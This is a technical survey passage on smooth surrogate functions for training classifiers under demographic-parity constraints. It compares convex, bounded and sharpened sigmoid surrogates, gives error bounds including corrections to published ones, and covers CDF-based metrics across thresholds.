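To keep the gap from exceeding some limit, both indicators can now be replaced with a convex function, which makes the expression convex. To keep the gap from falling below minus the limit, they are replaced with a concave function instead. The whole problem is then convex, even with curved surrogates.

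The hinge can serve as the convex function because it is never below the indicator, and $\min(1, z)$ can serve as the concave one because it is never above the indicator. For the eight people, these functions give an upper bound of 2.25 and a lower bound of −1.25 on the gap. The true gap of 0.5 is within these bounds, but they exclude no possible gap, because a difference between two rates is always between −1 and 1.

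Zhang's group therefore derive a tighter relation between the real and relaxed gaps. They compute the largest and smallest values that each gap could take for any classifier on the data. Their theorem links a model's distance from the real extreme to its distance from the relaxed one, so a developer can work out which relaxed limit guarantees a given real limit. If both real extremes are already within the limit, every classifier trained on those data meets it and no penalty is needed. In their example, a college admits students on grades alone, and 51% of men and 48% of women have high grades, so no admission rule based on grades can produce a gap above 0.03.

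When the data do need a constraint, the guarantee is hard to use. On a synthetic data set, Lohaus and colleagues found that no model satisfied both relaxed constraints when the real limit was 1.13 or less on each side. A limit of 1.13 already permits any gap, so no model qualified for the guarantee at any limit that would restrict the gap.

SearchFair, the method Lohaus and colleagues propose, trains with a convex surrogate but checks fairness with the hard gap. It minimises the loss plus a weight times the signed relaxed gap, then measures the hard gap of the resulting model. The model typically favours one group when the weight is 0 and the other when it is 1. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the hard gap on the underlying population changes continuously with the weight if the training problem is strongly convex and some technical conditions hold. If the models at the two ends favour opposite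 groups, the gap must then be zero at some weight in between. SearchFair looks for that weight by repeatedly halving the interval, ten times in their experiments, using the measured hard gap to choose which half to keep.

On all six data sets, SearchFair brought the hard gap very close to zero. Of the other methods compared, only a non-convex one by Cotter and colleagues did as well. On Adult, however, every method that achieved parity ended up close to a constant classifier, which has no gap because it gives everyone the same decision, but is useless to a lender.

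### Penalties that outgrow the loss

SearchFair needs a weight at which the favoured group changes, but such a weight may not exist. Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, show how an unbounded surrogate can prevent the change. Like SearchFair, their method takes the sign of the gap from a model trained without a penalty and then penalises the signed relaxed gap. This avoids the log-sigmoid's mistake in the table, since the penalty always pushes down the group that the decisions favour. But training may make the signed gap hugely negative at the expense of everything else.

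One of their experiments tested how a single outlier affects the surrogates. On a synthetic data set, the unpenalised model had an accuracy of 0.89 and a gap of 0.33. Training with the linear surrogate reduced the gap to 0.03 and accuracy to 0.74. They then added one point with extreme feature values, which the unpenalised model already classified correctly. With that point included, reaching the same gap with the linear surrogate reduced accuracy to 0.53, little better than guessing. With a log-sigmoid surrogate (in the sum form above), accuracy was 0.74 with or without the point.

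They also prove when the training objective has no minimum at all. Take a yes/no feature that is more common in the favoured group, A, and let its weight in the model fall towards minus infinity. Margins drop for everyone with the feature, so A's average falls faster than B's, and the linear gap decreases by the same amount for each unit of weight. The prediction loss rises, because people with the feature and a good outcome get ever lower scores, but the standard logistic loss rises no faster than a straight line. Once the fairness weight $\omega$ exceeds

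$$\omega^* = \frac{\text{share of all people with the feature and a good outcome}}{\text{share of A with the feature} - \text{share of B with the feature}},$$

the penalty wins, and the objective falls without limit. The feature with the lowest $\omega^*$ sets the limit for the whole model. On Adult, it is an indicator for working in protective services, with $\omega^* \approx 0.066$. Only 4% of people in the data have that occupation, so a developer who watches accuracy could miss the failure, although the likelihood of the outcomes under the model collapses. Ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights, stops the weight from becoming infinite but can still leave it large enough to do damage.

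A neural network learns its own features, so it can learn one with a low $\omega^*$. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained an image model from scratch on photographs of celebrities, the linear surrogate failed almost immediately, with mean log-likelihoods a thousand times worse than those of competing methods. The problem was milder for two models with pre-trained starting weights.

The log-sigmoid has been proposed as a replacement for the step because it has the same form as the logistic loss. For demographic parity, the replacement is $-\log\sigma(-z)$ for people whose true outcome was bad and $\log\sigma(z)$ for those whose outcome was good. Adding the penalty to the loss then gives ordinary logistic training with different weights on different people. For example, if the groups are the same size and the penalty strength $\omega$ is 0.1, good outcomes in the favoured group get a weight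 of 0.8 and bad ones 1.2, and these weights are reversed in the other group. As long as $\omega$ is no larger than the smaller group's share of the data, all the weights are non-negative, so for logistic regression the problem stays convex and cannot diverge.

Reweighting does not guarantee parity, so they also offer the log-sigmoid in the sum form. When divided by $\log 2$, it is never below the indicator, so limiting the relaxed gap also limits the hard one. The likelihood got worse, which they suspect is because the log-sigmoid penalizes confident scores. For the eight people, this upper bound is 2.16, only slightly tighter than the hinge's 2.25.

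The hinge and $\max(0, z)$ have corners, where the slope jumps. In their experiments, training with surrogates with corners took about ten times as long to converge as training with the smooth log-sigmoid. Training with $\max(0, z)$ also sometimes diverged, while training with the log-sigmoid difference never did, although both functions approach the same straight lines at the extremes. The convex-concave surrogate $\min(0, z)$, the mirror image of $\max(0, z)$, comes from a second paper by Zafar and colleagues, who let only misclassified people contribute because they wanted to compare error rates. Lohaus and colleagues found that this surrogate follows the hard gap better than the linear surrogate does, but still poorly, and that the resulting problem has no guarantee of a global optimum.

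### Bounded surrogates

The sigmoid is the best-known surrogate that stays between 0 and 1. Because of this bound, one person in a group of $m$ can change the group's average by at most $1/m$, however extreme their score, so the divergence that Bendekgey and Sudderth describe cannot occur. They list two drawbacks. The sigmoid is non-convex, so training can stop at a local minimum even in logistic regression. Its slope also fades to zero in both directions, so people far from the threshold have almost no gradient. On the large image and text data sets, it had slightly worse accuracy than their other surrogates.

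In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) chose $\tanh(c\max(0,z))$ because it converges to the indicator at every point as $c$ grows. They compared relaxations over a family of linear classifiers on the synthetic data that Lohaus's group had used, and theirs followed the hard gap most closely. A larger $c$ fits the indicator better but makes the gradient behave worse, and they chose $c = 3$ by experiment.

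Below the threshold, this shape's value and slope are both exactly 0, a drawback that the fit does not reveal. The penalty can lower the scores of approved members of the favoured group, but it cannot directly raise the scores of rejected members of the other group, however close they are to approval. Their scores can rise only indirectly, through parameters they share with approved applicants.

In tests on four data sets, the method of Padh and colleagues always lost the least accuracy of those compared, though some others reached smaller fairness gaps. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the surrogate, because Padh and colleagues trained a neural network with their own multi-objective procedure and took the other methods' results from Lohaus and colleagues, who had used kernel classifiers for most of them.

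The ramp, which Yao and colleagues trace to work by Goh and others in 2016, is simpler. It rises in a straight line near the threshold and is flat elsewhere. Rounding off its corners gives a smoothed step, and the cubic in the table is a textbook version. Khatti and colleagues built theirs with smoothing methods from the optimisation literature. They chose a tight, non-convex approximation so that a hard constraint on the relaxed measure would also limit the real one. Unlike the tanh, these symmetric surrogates have a nonzero slope for people just below the threshold as well as just above it. The width of the sloping part determines how sharp the surrogate is.

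### The surrogate-fairness gap

Yao and colleagues call the hard metric minus the relaxed metric, for the same model and data, the *surrogate-fairness gap*. For the parity gap it is

$$\frac{1}{m_A}\sum_{i\in A}\big[\mathbb{1}\{z_i>0\}-\phi(z_i)\big]-\frac{1}{m_B}\sum_{i\in B}\big[\mathbb{1}\{z_i>0\}-\phi(z_i)\big].$$

In the example, the surrogate-fairness gap is 0.5 for the linear surrogate, 0.35 for the sigmoid and 0.004 for the tanh. The absolute hard gap is at most the sum of the absolute relaxed gap and the absolute surrogate-fairness gap, but the penalty reduces only the relaxed gap. Errors can also cancel, so if a surrogate overstates both groups' positive rates by the same amount, the surrogate-fairness gap is zero even though both rates are wrong.

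With an unbounded surrogate, people far from the decision boundary can dominate the sum. Yao's group trained logistic classifiers on Adult, the bank data and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. They counted the people whose distance from the boundary was an outlier in a box plot. These *large-margin points* made up 7.61% of Adult, 5.12% of COMPAS and 0.82% of the bank data, and nearly all were on the positive side. The hard metric counts each positive point as one approval, while the linear surrogate weights it in proportion to its distance from the boundary.

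They then trained a linear classifier with each of five surrogates and measured the hard gap on new data. The "tuned sigmoid" is $\sigma(wz)$, where they picked $w$ from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to fairness on a validation set. The "balanced" columns show results with their proposed correction.

| Surrogate | Adult | Adult, balanced | Bank | Bank, balanced | COMPAS | COMPAS, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
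| No penalty | 0.182 | – | 0.192 | – | 0.281 | – |
| Linear | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| Hinge | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Sigmoid | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| Tuned sigmoid | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Every surrogate, including the linear one, removed most of the gap, so the counterexamples do not mean that the linear surrogate always fails. On Adult, which has the most large-margin points, the bounded surrogates left roughly half the gap that the linear one did. The evidence from the other two data sets is weaker. On the bank data, the standard deviations are between 0.03 and 0.05, larger than most of the gaps, and on COMPAS the surrogates differ by less than one standard deviation. The tuned sigmoid also had an extra setting that the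 developers chose for fairness, and it was slightly less accurate than the linear surrogate on all three data sets (0.805 against 0.810 on Adult), so part of its advantage may come from giving up some accuracy for fairness.

The balancing method multiplies group B's surrogate by a factor $\lambda$, chosen to make the surrogate-fairness gap zero for the current model:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{A's average surrogate} - \text{hard gap}}{\text{B's average surrogate}}.$$

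With the hinge, the averages for the eight people are 1.5 and 1.25, so $\lambda = (1.5-0.5)/1.25 = 0.8$, and the relaxed gap becomes $1.5 - 0.8\times1.25 = 0.5$, as it should be. The developer retrains with the new factor, recomputes it, and repeats until the factor stabilizes. If $\lambda$ is zero or negative, Yao and colleagues drop the correction and return to $\lambda = 1$.

Balancing reduced the hard gap for the unbounded surrogates, except for the hinge on COMPAS, where the gap did not change. It increased the gap for both sigmoids on Adult and for the plain sigmoid on the bank data. Yao and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause, because forcing the relaxed metric to match the hard metric on the training sample does not necessarily bring it closer to the gap in the population. The increases are also smaller than the standard deviations, so chance could explain them. Either way,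 balancing offers little benefit when the surrogate is already close to the indicator.

### Scores as decision probabilities

The sigmoid's output can be interpreted as the probability of a positive decision, rather than as an approximation to the step. Suppose a lender decides by lottery, and an applicant with a score of 0.6 gets the loan with probability 0.6. A group's expected positive rate is then its average score. Buyl and colleagues' FAIRRET uses this interpretation. Its formula for the metric contains no indicator, so the gradient is the metric's true gradient. For a group of 1,000 applicants, the actual positive rate would have a standard deviation of at most 0.016 around the expected rate.

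The interpretation fits the sigmoid because most classifiers, including logistic regression and many neural networks, compute a raw score that can be any real number and then apply a sigmoid to turn it into a probability. A sigmoid surrogate on the raw score is therefore the same as a linear surrogate on the probability. Whether a surrogate counts as linear or bounded depends on whether its input is the raw score or the probability.

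The objection is that lenders and employers generally apply a threshold, and an auditor counts their actual decisions. If the eight scores are probabilities, both groups average 0.5, and the lottery would approve two people from each group on average. The relaxed gap of zero is correct for the lottery, but a lender who applies a threshold of 0.5 to the same scores approves three people from A and one from B.

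Switching to a lottery would make the metric accurate, but two applicants with identical files could get different answers. An applicant who scores 0.9 would be refused one time in ten, and one who scores 0.2 would be approved one time in five. Few lenders would want to defend that to a customer. The lottery and the threshold agree only when nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and a plain sigmoid does nothing to push them there.

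## Setting the sharpness

Near the threshold, a plain sigmoid counts each applicant as roughly half an approval. To bring it closer to the step, a developer multiplies the margin by a factor $s$, the *sharpness*, before applying the sigmoid:

$$\phi(z)=\sigma(sz),\qquad z=f(x)-t.$$

The curve's value at the threshold stays at 0.5, but its slope there is $s/4$, so a larger $s$ makes the curve steeper there. Some papers instead divide the margin by a *temperature* equal to $1/s$.

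### Accuracy against reach

The eight applicants from the first example illustrate the trade-off in increasing $s$. Group A's scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and group B's are 0.8, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the hard gap is 0.5 and the adverse impact ratio is one third. The last three columns give the size of the relaxed gap's gradient with respect to a single applicant's score.

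| Sharpness | Relaxed gap | Relaxed ratio | B's 0.45 | A's 0.6 | A's 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.267 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.478 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |
| 200 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

At $s=1$, the gradient is almost the same for everyone, but the relaxed metric is badly wrong. Its ratio of 0.92 easily passes the four-fifths rule, which the real decisions fail by a wide margin. At $s=200$, the relaxed gap is correct to three decimal places, but no applicant has a useful gradient, so training has nearly the same problem as with the original metric.

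In a group of $m$ people, the gradient for one person is $s\,\sigma(sz)(1-\sigma(sz))/m$. Raising $s$ increases the first factor, but the product of the two sigmoid terms shrinks exponentially once $s|z|$ is large. For a given margin $z$, the gradient is largest at $s\approx 1.54/|z|$. This is about 31 for B's applicant at 0.45 and about 4 for A's applicant at 0.9, so no single sharpness maximizes the gradient for both.

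The sloping part of the curve extends roughly $1/s$ on each side of the threshold. The slope is 79% of its peak at a distance of $1/s$, 18% at $3/s$, and below 3% at $5/s$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any number above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so at $s=200$, software that computes the slope as $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ returns zero for all four approved applicants.

The effect of a given $s$ depends on the scale of the scores. Near 0.5, a probability changes a quarter as fast as the raw score behind it, so a sharpness of 50 on probabilities matches about 12.5 on raw scores. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) uses 8 for a model of the COMPAS data, on scores with a threshold of 0.5. Padh and colleagues chose 3 for their tanh and left the effect of this constant on training to future work.

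Training can also change the effective sharpness, because the relaxed metric depends only on the product of $s$ and the margin. Suppose $s$ is 10 and training moves all eight scores 90% closer to the threshold. The relaxed gap falls from 0.267 to 0.040, but every decision stays the same. The prediction loss discourages this, because scores closer to the threshold fit the outcomes worse, but a heavily weighted fairness penalty may outweigh the prediction loss.

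### The link to density estimation

If every score in a group rises by the same small amount, the relaxed positive rate rises at the rate

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s\,\sigma'\big(s(f(x_i)-t)\big).$$

This expression is a *kernel density estimate*. It estimates how densely data lie around a point by putting a small bump on each observation and adding up the heights of the bumps at that point. The width of the bumps is the *bandwidth*, here $1/s$. The slope of the relaxed rate therefore estimates the score density at the threshold, $p(t)$. Once each term also includes the slope of that person's score, the sum estimates $p(t)\,v(t)$, the gradient of the rate in the population, which is lost when the rate is computed as a hard count in a sample.

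Wide bumps bring in people whose decisions are not close to changing, which biases the estimate. Narrow bumps leave only a few people to average, which makes it noisy. For the sigmoid, the standard approximations are

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{\pi^2}{6s^2}\,p''(t),\qquad \text{variance}\approx\frac{s\,p(t)}{6m},$$

so doubling $s$ cuts the bias to a quarter and doubles the variance. The second formula has a convenient reading. If about $n$ members of the group score within $3/s$ of the threshold, the typical error from noise is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the true slope. Take a group of 1,000 in which 2% of people score in each strip of width 0.01 near the threshold. At $s=50$, 240 people are close enough and the noise is about 6%. At $s=200$, there are 60 and the noise is 13%. At $s=5{,}000$, only two or three people remain and the estimate is close to worthless.

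Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, build their fairness penalty by estimating each group's score density with bumps shaped like the normal curve and taking the area above the threshold as the positive rate. That area is an average of normal CDFs, one per person, so the method is equivalent to using the normal CDF as the surrogate, although they present it as a direct computation that needs no proxy for the fairness metric.

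They also argue that a rough choice of bandwidth is good enough. They tested this by drawing 10,000 values from a normal distribution centred on 0.5, so the true share above 0.5 was one half. The estimated share was 0.5055, 0.5083 and 0.5091 for bandwidths of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, although the estimated density curve changed a lot. This supports their claim for the value of the penalty. But gradient descent uses the penalty's slope, and their formula for the slope is a weighted density estimate. For the same 10,000 draws, the noise in the density at 0.5 would be about 3% at a bandwidth of 0.1 and 27% at 0.001. A developer who checks only that the relaxed rate looks right can therefore miss a very noisy gradient.

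### Raising the sharpness during training

A soft surrogate gives a usable gradient for more people, but a sharp one matches the metric more closely, so one compromise is to start soft and sharpen gradually. Researchers do this in many problems where a smooth function replaces a yes/no choice. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026), which searches for subgroups in which two populations differ, lowers its temperature linearly from 0.2 to 0.05. For a sigmoid, where $s$ is the inverse of the temperature, this would raise $s$ from 5 to 20.

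*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) compares fixed temperatures with schedules that gradually lower the temperature, using decision trees whose tests are sigmoids. At a temperature of 100, the sigmoid was almost a straight line with near-zero gradients. Training at a low temperature from the start also failed, which the paper attributes to numerically unstable gradients. A gradual schedule was necessary, but starting at a higher temperature than needed made the result worse.

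A schedule also needs tuning. *Understanding axial attention in TSFMs through single location regression* (2026), a study of time-series models, found that performance depended heavily on the schedule and that searching for one that worked from every starting point complicated training. The study lowered its inverse temperature, the counterpart of $s$, during training, so whether it is better to raise or lower $s$ may depend on the problem.

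None of these experiments involved a fairness penalty, whose value can change with $s$. Raising $s$ from 10 to 50 increases the relaxed gap of the eight applicants from 0.267 to 0.478 without changing their scores. The total loss rises with it, so a developer can't use the loss to compare models saved before and after the change. Comparing their hard gaps on separate data is safer.

### How far the hard gap can exceed the relaxed one

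Suppose the surrogate gives every approved person a value of at least $1-\gamma$ and every rejected person a value of at most $\gamma$, for some $\gamma$ below one half. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the groups' real positive rates and $R_A$ and $R_B$ their relaxed rates. $R_A$ is lowest when everyone approved in A has a value of $1-\gamma$ and everyone rejected has 0. $R_B$ is highest when everyone approved in B has a value of 1 and everyone rejected has $\gamma$. Hence

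$$R_A\ge(1-\gamma)P_A,\qquad R_B\le P_B+\gamma(1-P_B)=\gamma+(1-\gamma)P_B.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $R_A-R_B\ge(1-\gamma)(P_A-P_B)-\gamma$. If the relaxed gap is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$P_A-P_B\le\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

and swapping the groups gives the same limit in the other direction.

No smaller bound holds in general. Let $\gamma=0.2$, and let the surrogate values be 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 in group A and 0.2 for all four people in group B. Both groups average 0.2, so the relaxed gap is 0. But one person in A is approved and nobody in B is, so the hard gap is 0.25, which equals the bound of $0.2/0.8$.

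Two published bounds are smaller. Khatti and colleagues state $\varepsilon+\gamma$, which would be 0.2 in this example. A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0, but the example does not need it to. With $s=10$, scores of 0.64, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 in A and four scores of 0.36 in B give a relaxed gap of 0.008. Their bound is then 0.208, but the hard gap is still 0.25.

The cause is a missing factor of 2. In the proof, Khatti and colleagues rescale the surrogate to run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. This doubles all distances, so a value that was within $\gamma$ of 1 is now within $2\gamma$ of 1, but the proof still uses $\gamma$. Restoring the factor gives $\varepsilon+2\gamma$, which is correct but looser than $(\varepsilon+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ whenever $\varepsilon+2\gamma<1$.

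Yao and colleagues, whose theorem Khatti's group adapted, state a bound of $\tfrac12\varepsilon+\gamma$ for the sigmoid. The proof in their appendix assumes a surrogate that passes through the origin and takes opposite values on either side of it. The bound is correct for such a surrogate running from −1 to 1, but the proof does not cover the sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the origin. The last row of the table above is a counterexample. At $s=200$, every value is within 0.00005 of 0 or 1 and the relaxed gap is 0.5, so the stated bound is about 0.25, half the true gap.

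These corrections and counterexamples are direct calculations, not results from either paper. The first correction makes little practical difference. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.05$, it raises the bound from 0.060 to 0.063. Khatti's main point still holds: a strict limit on an accurate surrogate also limits the real gap. The factor of one half in the other bound is more serious, because a developer who relied on it would set the relaxed limit about twice as high as it should be.

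### Allowing for people near the threshold

The condition on $\gamma$ applies to every person, and in a large data set somebody nearly always scores close to the threshold. Yao and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which $k$ people may break the condition. It adds

$$\frac12\left(\frac1{m_A}+\frac1{m_B}\right)k$$

to their first bound. For a surrogate between 0 and 1, the correction is similar. An exception is still on the right side of 0.5, so its value can miss the required range by at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$. With $k_A$ exceptions in one group and $k_B$ in the other, the steps above give

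$$\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma+\left(\tfrac12-\gamma\right)\left(k_A/m_A+k_B/m_B\right)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Exceptions count as a share of their own group. In the bank data, 100 exceptions among the 1,978 clients in the smaller age group would add up to about 0.025, while 100 among the other 39,210 would add up to about 0.001. Yao and colleagues conclude from their version that groups of similar size are easier to treat fairly. When they evened out the group sizes in the training data, by dropping members of the larger group or duplicating members of the smaller one, the hard gap shrank, though accuracy sometimes fell.

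They also conclude that a moderate $s$ can be enough, because the bound tolerates a few exceptions. That depends on how many people score near the threshold. Suppose again that 2% of each group scores in every strip of width 0.01. At $s=50$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the exceptions are everyone within 0.059 of the threshold, or 24% of each group. Even with a relaxed gap of zero, the hard gap could then be as large as 0.28.

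A bound based on the density of scores is tighter, because it allows for most exceptions being only slightly off. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which deals with fairness across small subgroups such as older Black women, proves one for a whole population. If neither group's density exceeds $L$ within a distance $d$ of the threshold, the hard and relaxed gaps differ by at most

$$\frac{4L\log 2}{s}+2e^{-ds}.$$

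The first term comes from the area between the sigmoid and the step, which is $2\log 2/s$. Multiplying this area by the highest density gives the largest error near the threshold for one group, and doubling that covers both groups. The second term covers everyone further from the threshold. With $L=2$ and $d=0.2$, the limit is 0.11 at $s=50$ and 0.028 at $s=200$.

The actual error is often smaller still. The sigmoid counts people just below the threshold as partly approved and people just above it as partly rejected, and these errors mostly cancel if the density is about the same on both sides. The remaining error in a group's positive rate is approximately $-\pi^2p'(t)/(6s^2)$, so it depends on how steeply the density rises or falls at the threshold and shrinks in proportion to $1/s^2$.

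The same paper has experimental evidence for sharpening. Its method applies a sharpened sigmoid to the predicted probabilities, and one test used the raw probabilities instead. On the Adult dataset, this raised the prediction loss by about 0.14 at the same low level of unfairness in the hard decisions. That is a large increase compared with the loss of 0.38 in the full method's main result on Adult.

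### Requested and achieved ratios

Khatti and colleagues measured how closely a model's decisions follow the limit a developer sets. They trained a neural network on Adult, comparing men and women, and a single-layer model on Law School, a data set about law students, comparing racial groups. For a range of values $\delta$, they required each group's relaxed positive rate to be at least $\delta$ times the other's. They then computed the ratio of positive rates in the model's real decisions.

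Without scaling, the smoothed step almost achieved the requested ratio, but the sigmoid fell far short. With both surrogates scaled by 50, the requested and achieved ratios matched closely wherever the limit had any effect. The limit began to have an effect at requested ratios of around 0.7 to 0.8 on Law School and 0.3 to 0.4 on Adult. A model that reproduced the recorded outcomes perfectly would already have ratios of 0.78 and 0.36, respectively, so lower requests changed nothing. These results are for the training data, and Khatti's group report similar results on test data.

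The unscaled sigmoid fails because its outputs span too narrow a range. Both models output probabilities, so with a threshold of 0.5 the margins lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and their sigmoids lie between 0.38 and 0.62. Even if a model approved everyone in one group and nobody in the other, with complete confidence, the relaxed ratio would be 0.61. The model therefore meets any required ratio up to that level, whatever it decides.

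The smoothed step doesn't have this problem because it covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 over the same margins. Its slope at the threshold is also close to 1, compared with 0.25 for the sigmoid. The unscaled comparison therefore partly reflects a difference in sharpness, and a sigmoid with $s=4$ would have been a fairer baseline. At a scale of 50, the difference between the two shapes mattered much less.

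Khatti's group ran the same experiment with a limit on covariance. A tighter limit did change the achieved ratio, but they found it hard to tell which limit would produce a given ratio. The covariance reflects average margins rather than decisions, and its scale depends on the group sizes.

Even a limit on the parity gap would not determine the ratio, which also depends on how common approvals are. A developer who wants a particular ratio has to train with several covariance limits and measure the resulting ratio each time. With a sharp surrogate, the developer can constrain the ratio directly.

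### When sharpening goes too far

Yao and colleagues warn that too large a factor shrinks the gradient, which makes training harder. Khatti and colleagues considered this risk but did not see the problem with their algorithm, and they got better results with larger factors.

The density estimate reconciles much of this. In a large population, raising $s$ does not shrink the average gradient, because fewer people contribute but each contributes more. The average approaches $p(t)\,v(t)$. An individual's gradient vanishes as $s$ grows unless their score is exactly at the threshold, so a value of $s$ that is harmless with 20,000 people can leave nobody in a sample of eight with a usable gradient.

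Khatti's main experiments used conditions in which a sharp surrogate was unlikely to cause problems. They computed each gradient from the full training set, which for Adult included 8,612 women. If 1% of them scored in each strip of width 0.01 near the threshold, about 1,000 would be within $3/s$ at a scale of 50, and the noise would be around 3%. That scale isn't extreme either, since it corresponds to about 12.5 on raw scores near the threshold, and Yao's group tried values up to 16. Khatti's training times are not broken down by scale, so we can't tell from them whether sharper surrogates took longer. The finding supports a scale of 50 on probabilities with thousands of people per gradient, but it gives little evidence about a scale of 500 or about small samples.

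Before choosing $s$, a developer can count how many members of the smaller group score within $3/s$ of the threshold in the data used to compute each gradient. A count of 100 means noise of about 10%, and a count of 10 means about 30%. Scores change during training, so the developer needs to repeat the count. If the count is too low at the sharpness the error bound requires, the developer has to compute each gradient from more people or accept a less accurate surrogate.

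## Relaxing metrics that cover every threshold

A surrogate placed at one threshold is of little use to a lender who hasn't chosen a threshold yet. Franks and Miroshnikov instead smooth each group's whole CDF and average the gap between the smoothed curves. Some other researchers avoid the surrogate by matching the groups' scores directly, while others fix the share of people approved instead of the threshold.

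### Smoothing the whole CDF

The general metric averages a cost over a distribution $\mu$ of thresholds. Most useful costs depend only on the gap between the two CDFs, so we can write the cost as $h(\text{gap})$, where $h$ is the absolute value for the Wasserstein-1 distance and the square for the Cramér distance. Franks and Miroshnikov replace each empirical CDF with

$$F_A^{(s)}(t) = 1-\frac{1}{m_A}\sum_{i\in A} r_s\big(f(x_i)-t\big),$$

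where $r_s$ is a surrogate with sharpness $s$. The relaxed metric is then

$$\int h\big(D_s(t)\big)\,\mu(dt),\qquad D_s(t)=F_B^{(s)}(t)-F_A^{(s)}(t).$$

The surrogate must be continuous and nondecreasing, have a bounded slope, and rise from 0 to 1. These conditions make $F_A^{(s)}$ a CDF whose slope never exceeds the surrogate's maximum slope. As $s$ grows, $r_s(z)$ must also approach the indicator at every margin $z$, including $z=0$, where the indicator is 0 because the model rejects people who score exactly $t$.

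Under these conditions the relaxed metric converges to the original. At each threshold, every person's surrogate value approaches 0 or 1, so the group averages approach the true rates. The cost function is continuous and the rates stay between 0 and 1, so the average cost converges too. This argument can fail for ratio metrics, because the logarithm of a rate has no lower limit as the rate approaches zero. For the first eight applicants, group B's positive rate is zero at thresholds from 0.8 up to 0.9, while A's is 0.25, so the log ratio is infinite there. A developer who wants to use a ratio has to exclude those thresholds.

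For the sigmoid, the smoothed CDF is the CDF the group would have if we added random noise to every score, with the noise drawn from a logistic distribution and divided by $s$. When all thresholds have equal weight, this noise can never increase the Wasserstein-1 or Cramér distance, so any error in the relaxed metric makes the model look fairer than it is.

The size of the error depends on how the metric penalises the gap at each threshold. At $s=20$, the Wasserstein-1 distance for the eight applicants falls only from 0.1625 to 0.161, but the Cramér distance falls from 0.059 to 0.038. Noise spreads a gap over neighbouring thresholds, which preserves its area but lowers its peak. The Cramér distance falls more because it squares the gap, which gives peaks more weight. The drop is this large mainly because the CDF of a group of four jumps by 0.25 at each score. Large groups have smoother CDFs,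 so their Cramér distance falls less.

### When many people share a score

The plain sigmoid fails the condition at $z=0$, where its value is one half at any sharpness. Suppose a tree ensemble gives 30% of group B a score of exactly 0.5, the lender's threshold. The model rejects them all, but the sigmoid counts each as half an approval, so B's relaxed positive rate stays 15 percentage points too high however large $s$ becomes.

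Franks and Miroshnikov offer a shifted sigmoid, $\sigma\big(s(z-1/\sqrt{s})\big)$, as a remedy. At $z=0$ its value is $\sigma(-\sqrt{s})$, which approaches zero as $s$ grows. The shift $1/\sqrt{s}$ also approaches zero, but so slowly that it can cause more error than the ties. At $s=50$ the shift is 0.14, so a penalty meant for a threshold of 0.5 acts as if the threshold were 0.64. The relaxed gap for the eight applicants is then 0.27, compared with 0.48 for the plain sigmoid and a true gap of 0.5.

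Their other example is a ramp that is 0 up to $z=0$ and rises in a straight line to 1 at $z=1/s$. It also treats ties correctly, and at $s=50$ its midpoint is only 0.01 above the threshold.

If $\mu$ spreads its weight smoothly over a range, the plain sigmoid is sufficient. Only thresholds equal to a shared score cause problems, and $\mu$ gives them zero total weight. The shift also matters less, because it moves both CDFs by the same amount and so changes the area between them only at the ends of the range. The problem is confined to metrics that put weight on particular thresholds, such as the parity gap at a single threshold, or the rank-based metric for a model with many tied scores.

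### Averaging over sampled or fixed thresholds

A computer can't evaluate the integrand at every threshold. One estimator that Franks and Miroshnikov propose draws $T$ thresholds at random from $\mu$, computes the relaxed gap at each, and averages the costs. Each training step needs one surrogate value per person per threshold, or $T(m_A+m_B)$ in total.

The random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. For the eight applicants, the gap at a random threshold has a standard deviation of 0.18, so 20 thresholds estimate the Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.1625 with a typical error of 0.04. That is large for one step, but the errors average out over training if each step draws new thresholds. Sharper surrogates make the gradient noisier. At $s=50$, an applicant with a score of 0.45 gets nearly all of their gradient from thresholds within 0.06 of that score, and there is an 8% chance that none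 of the 20 thresholds falls in that range.

Another estimator uses a fixed grid with spacing $\Delta t=1/T$ and weights each grid point by the density of $\mu$. It takes the same amount of computation but has no random error. Its error comes from treating the integrand as constant between neighbouring grid points. The relaxed gap can change by about $s\,\Delta t$ over that distance and the weights can change too, so the error is of order $(s+1)\Delta t$. If a developer increases $s$ to get closer to the hard metric, $\Delta t$ has to shrink faster than $1/s$ for the error to go to zero.

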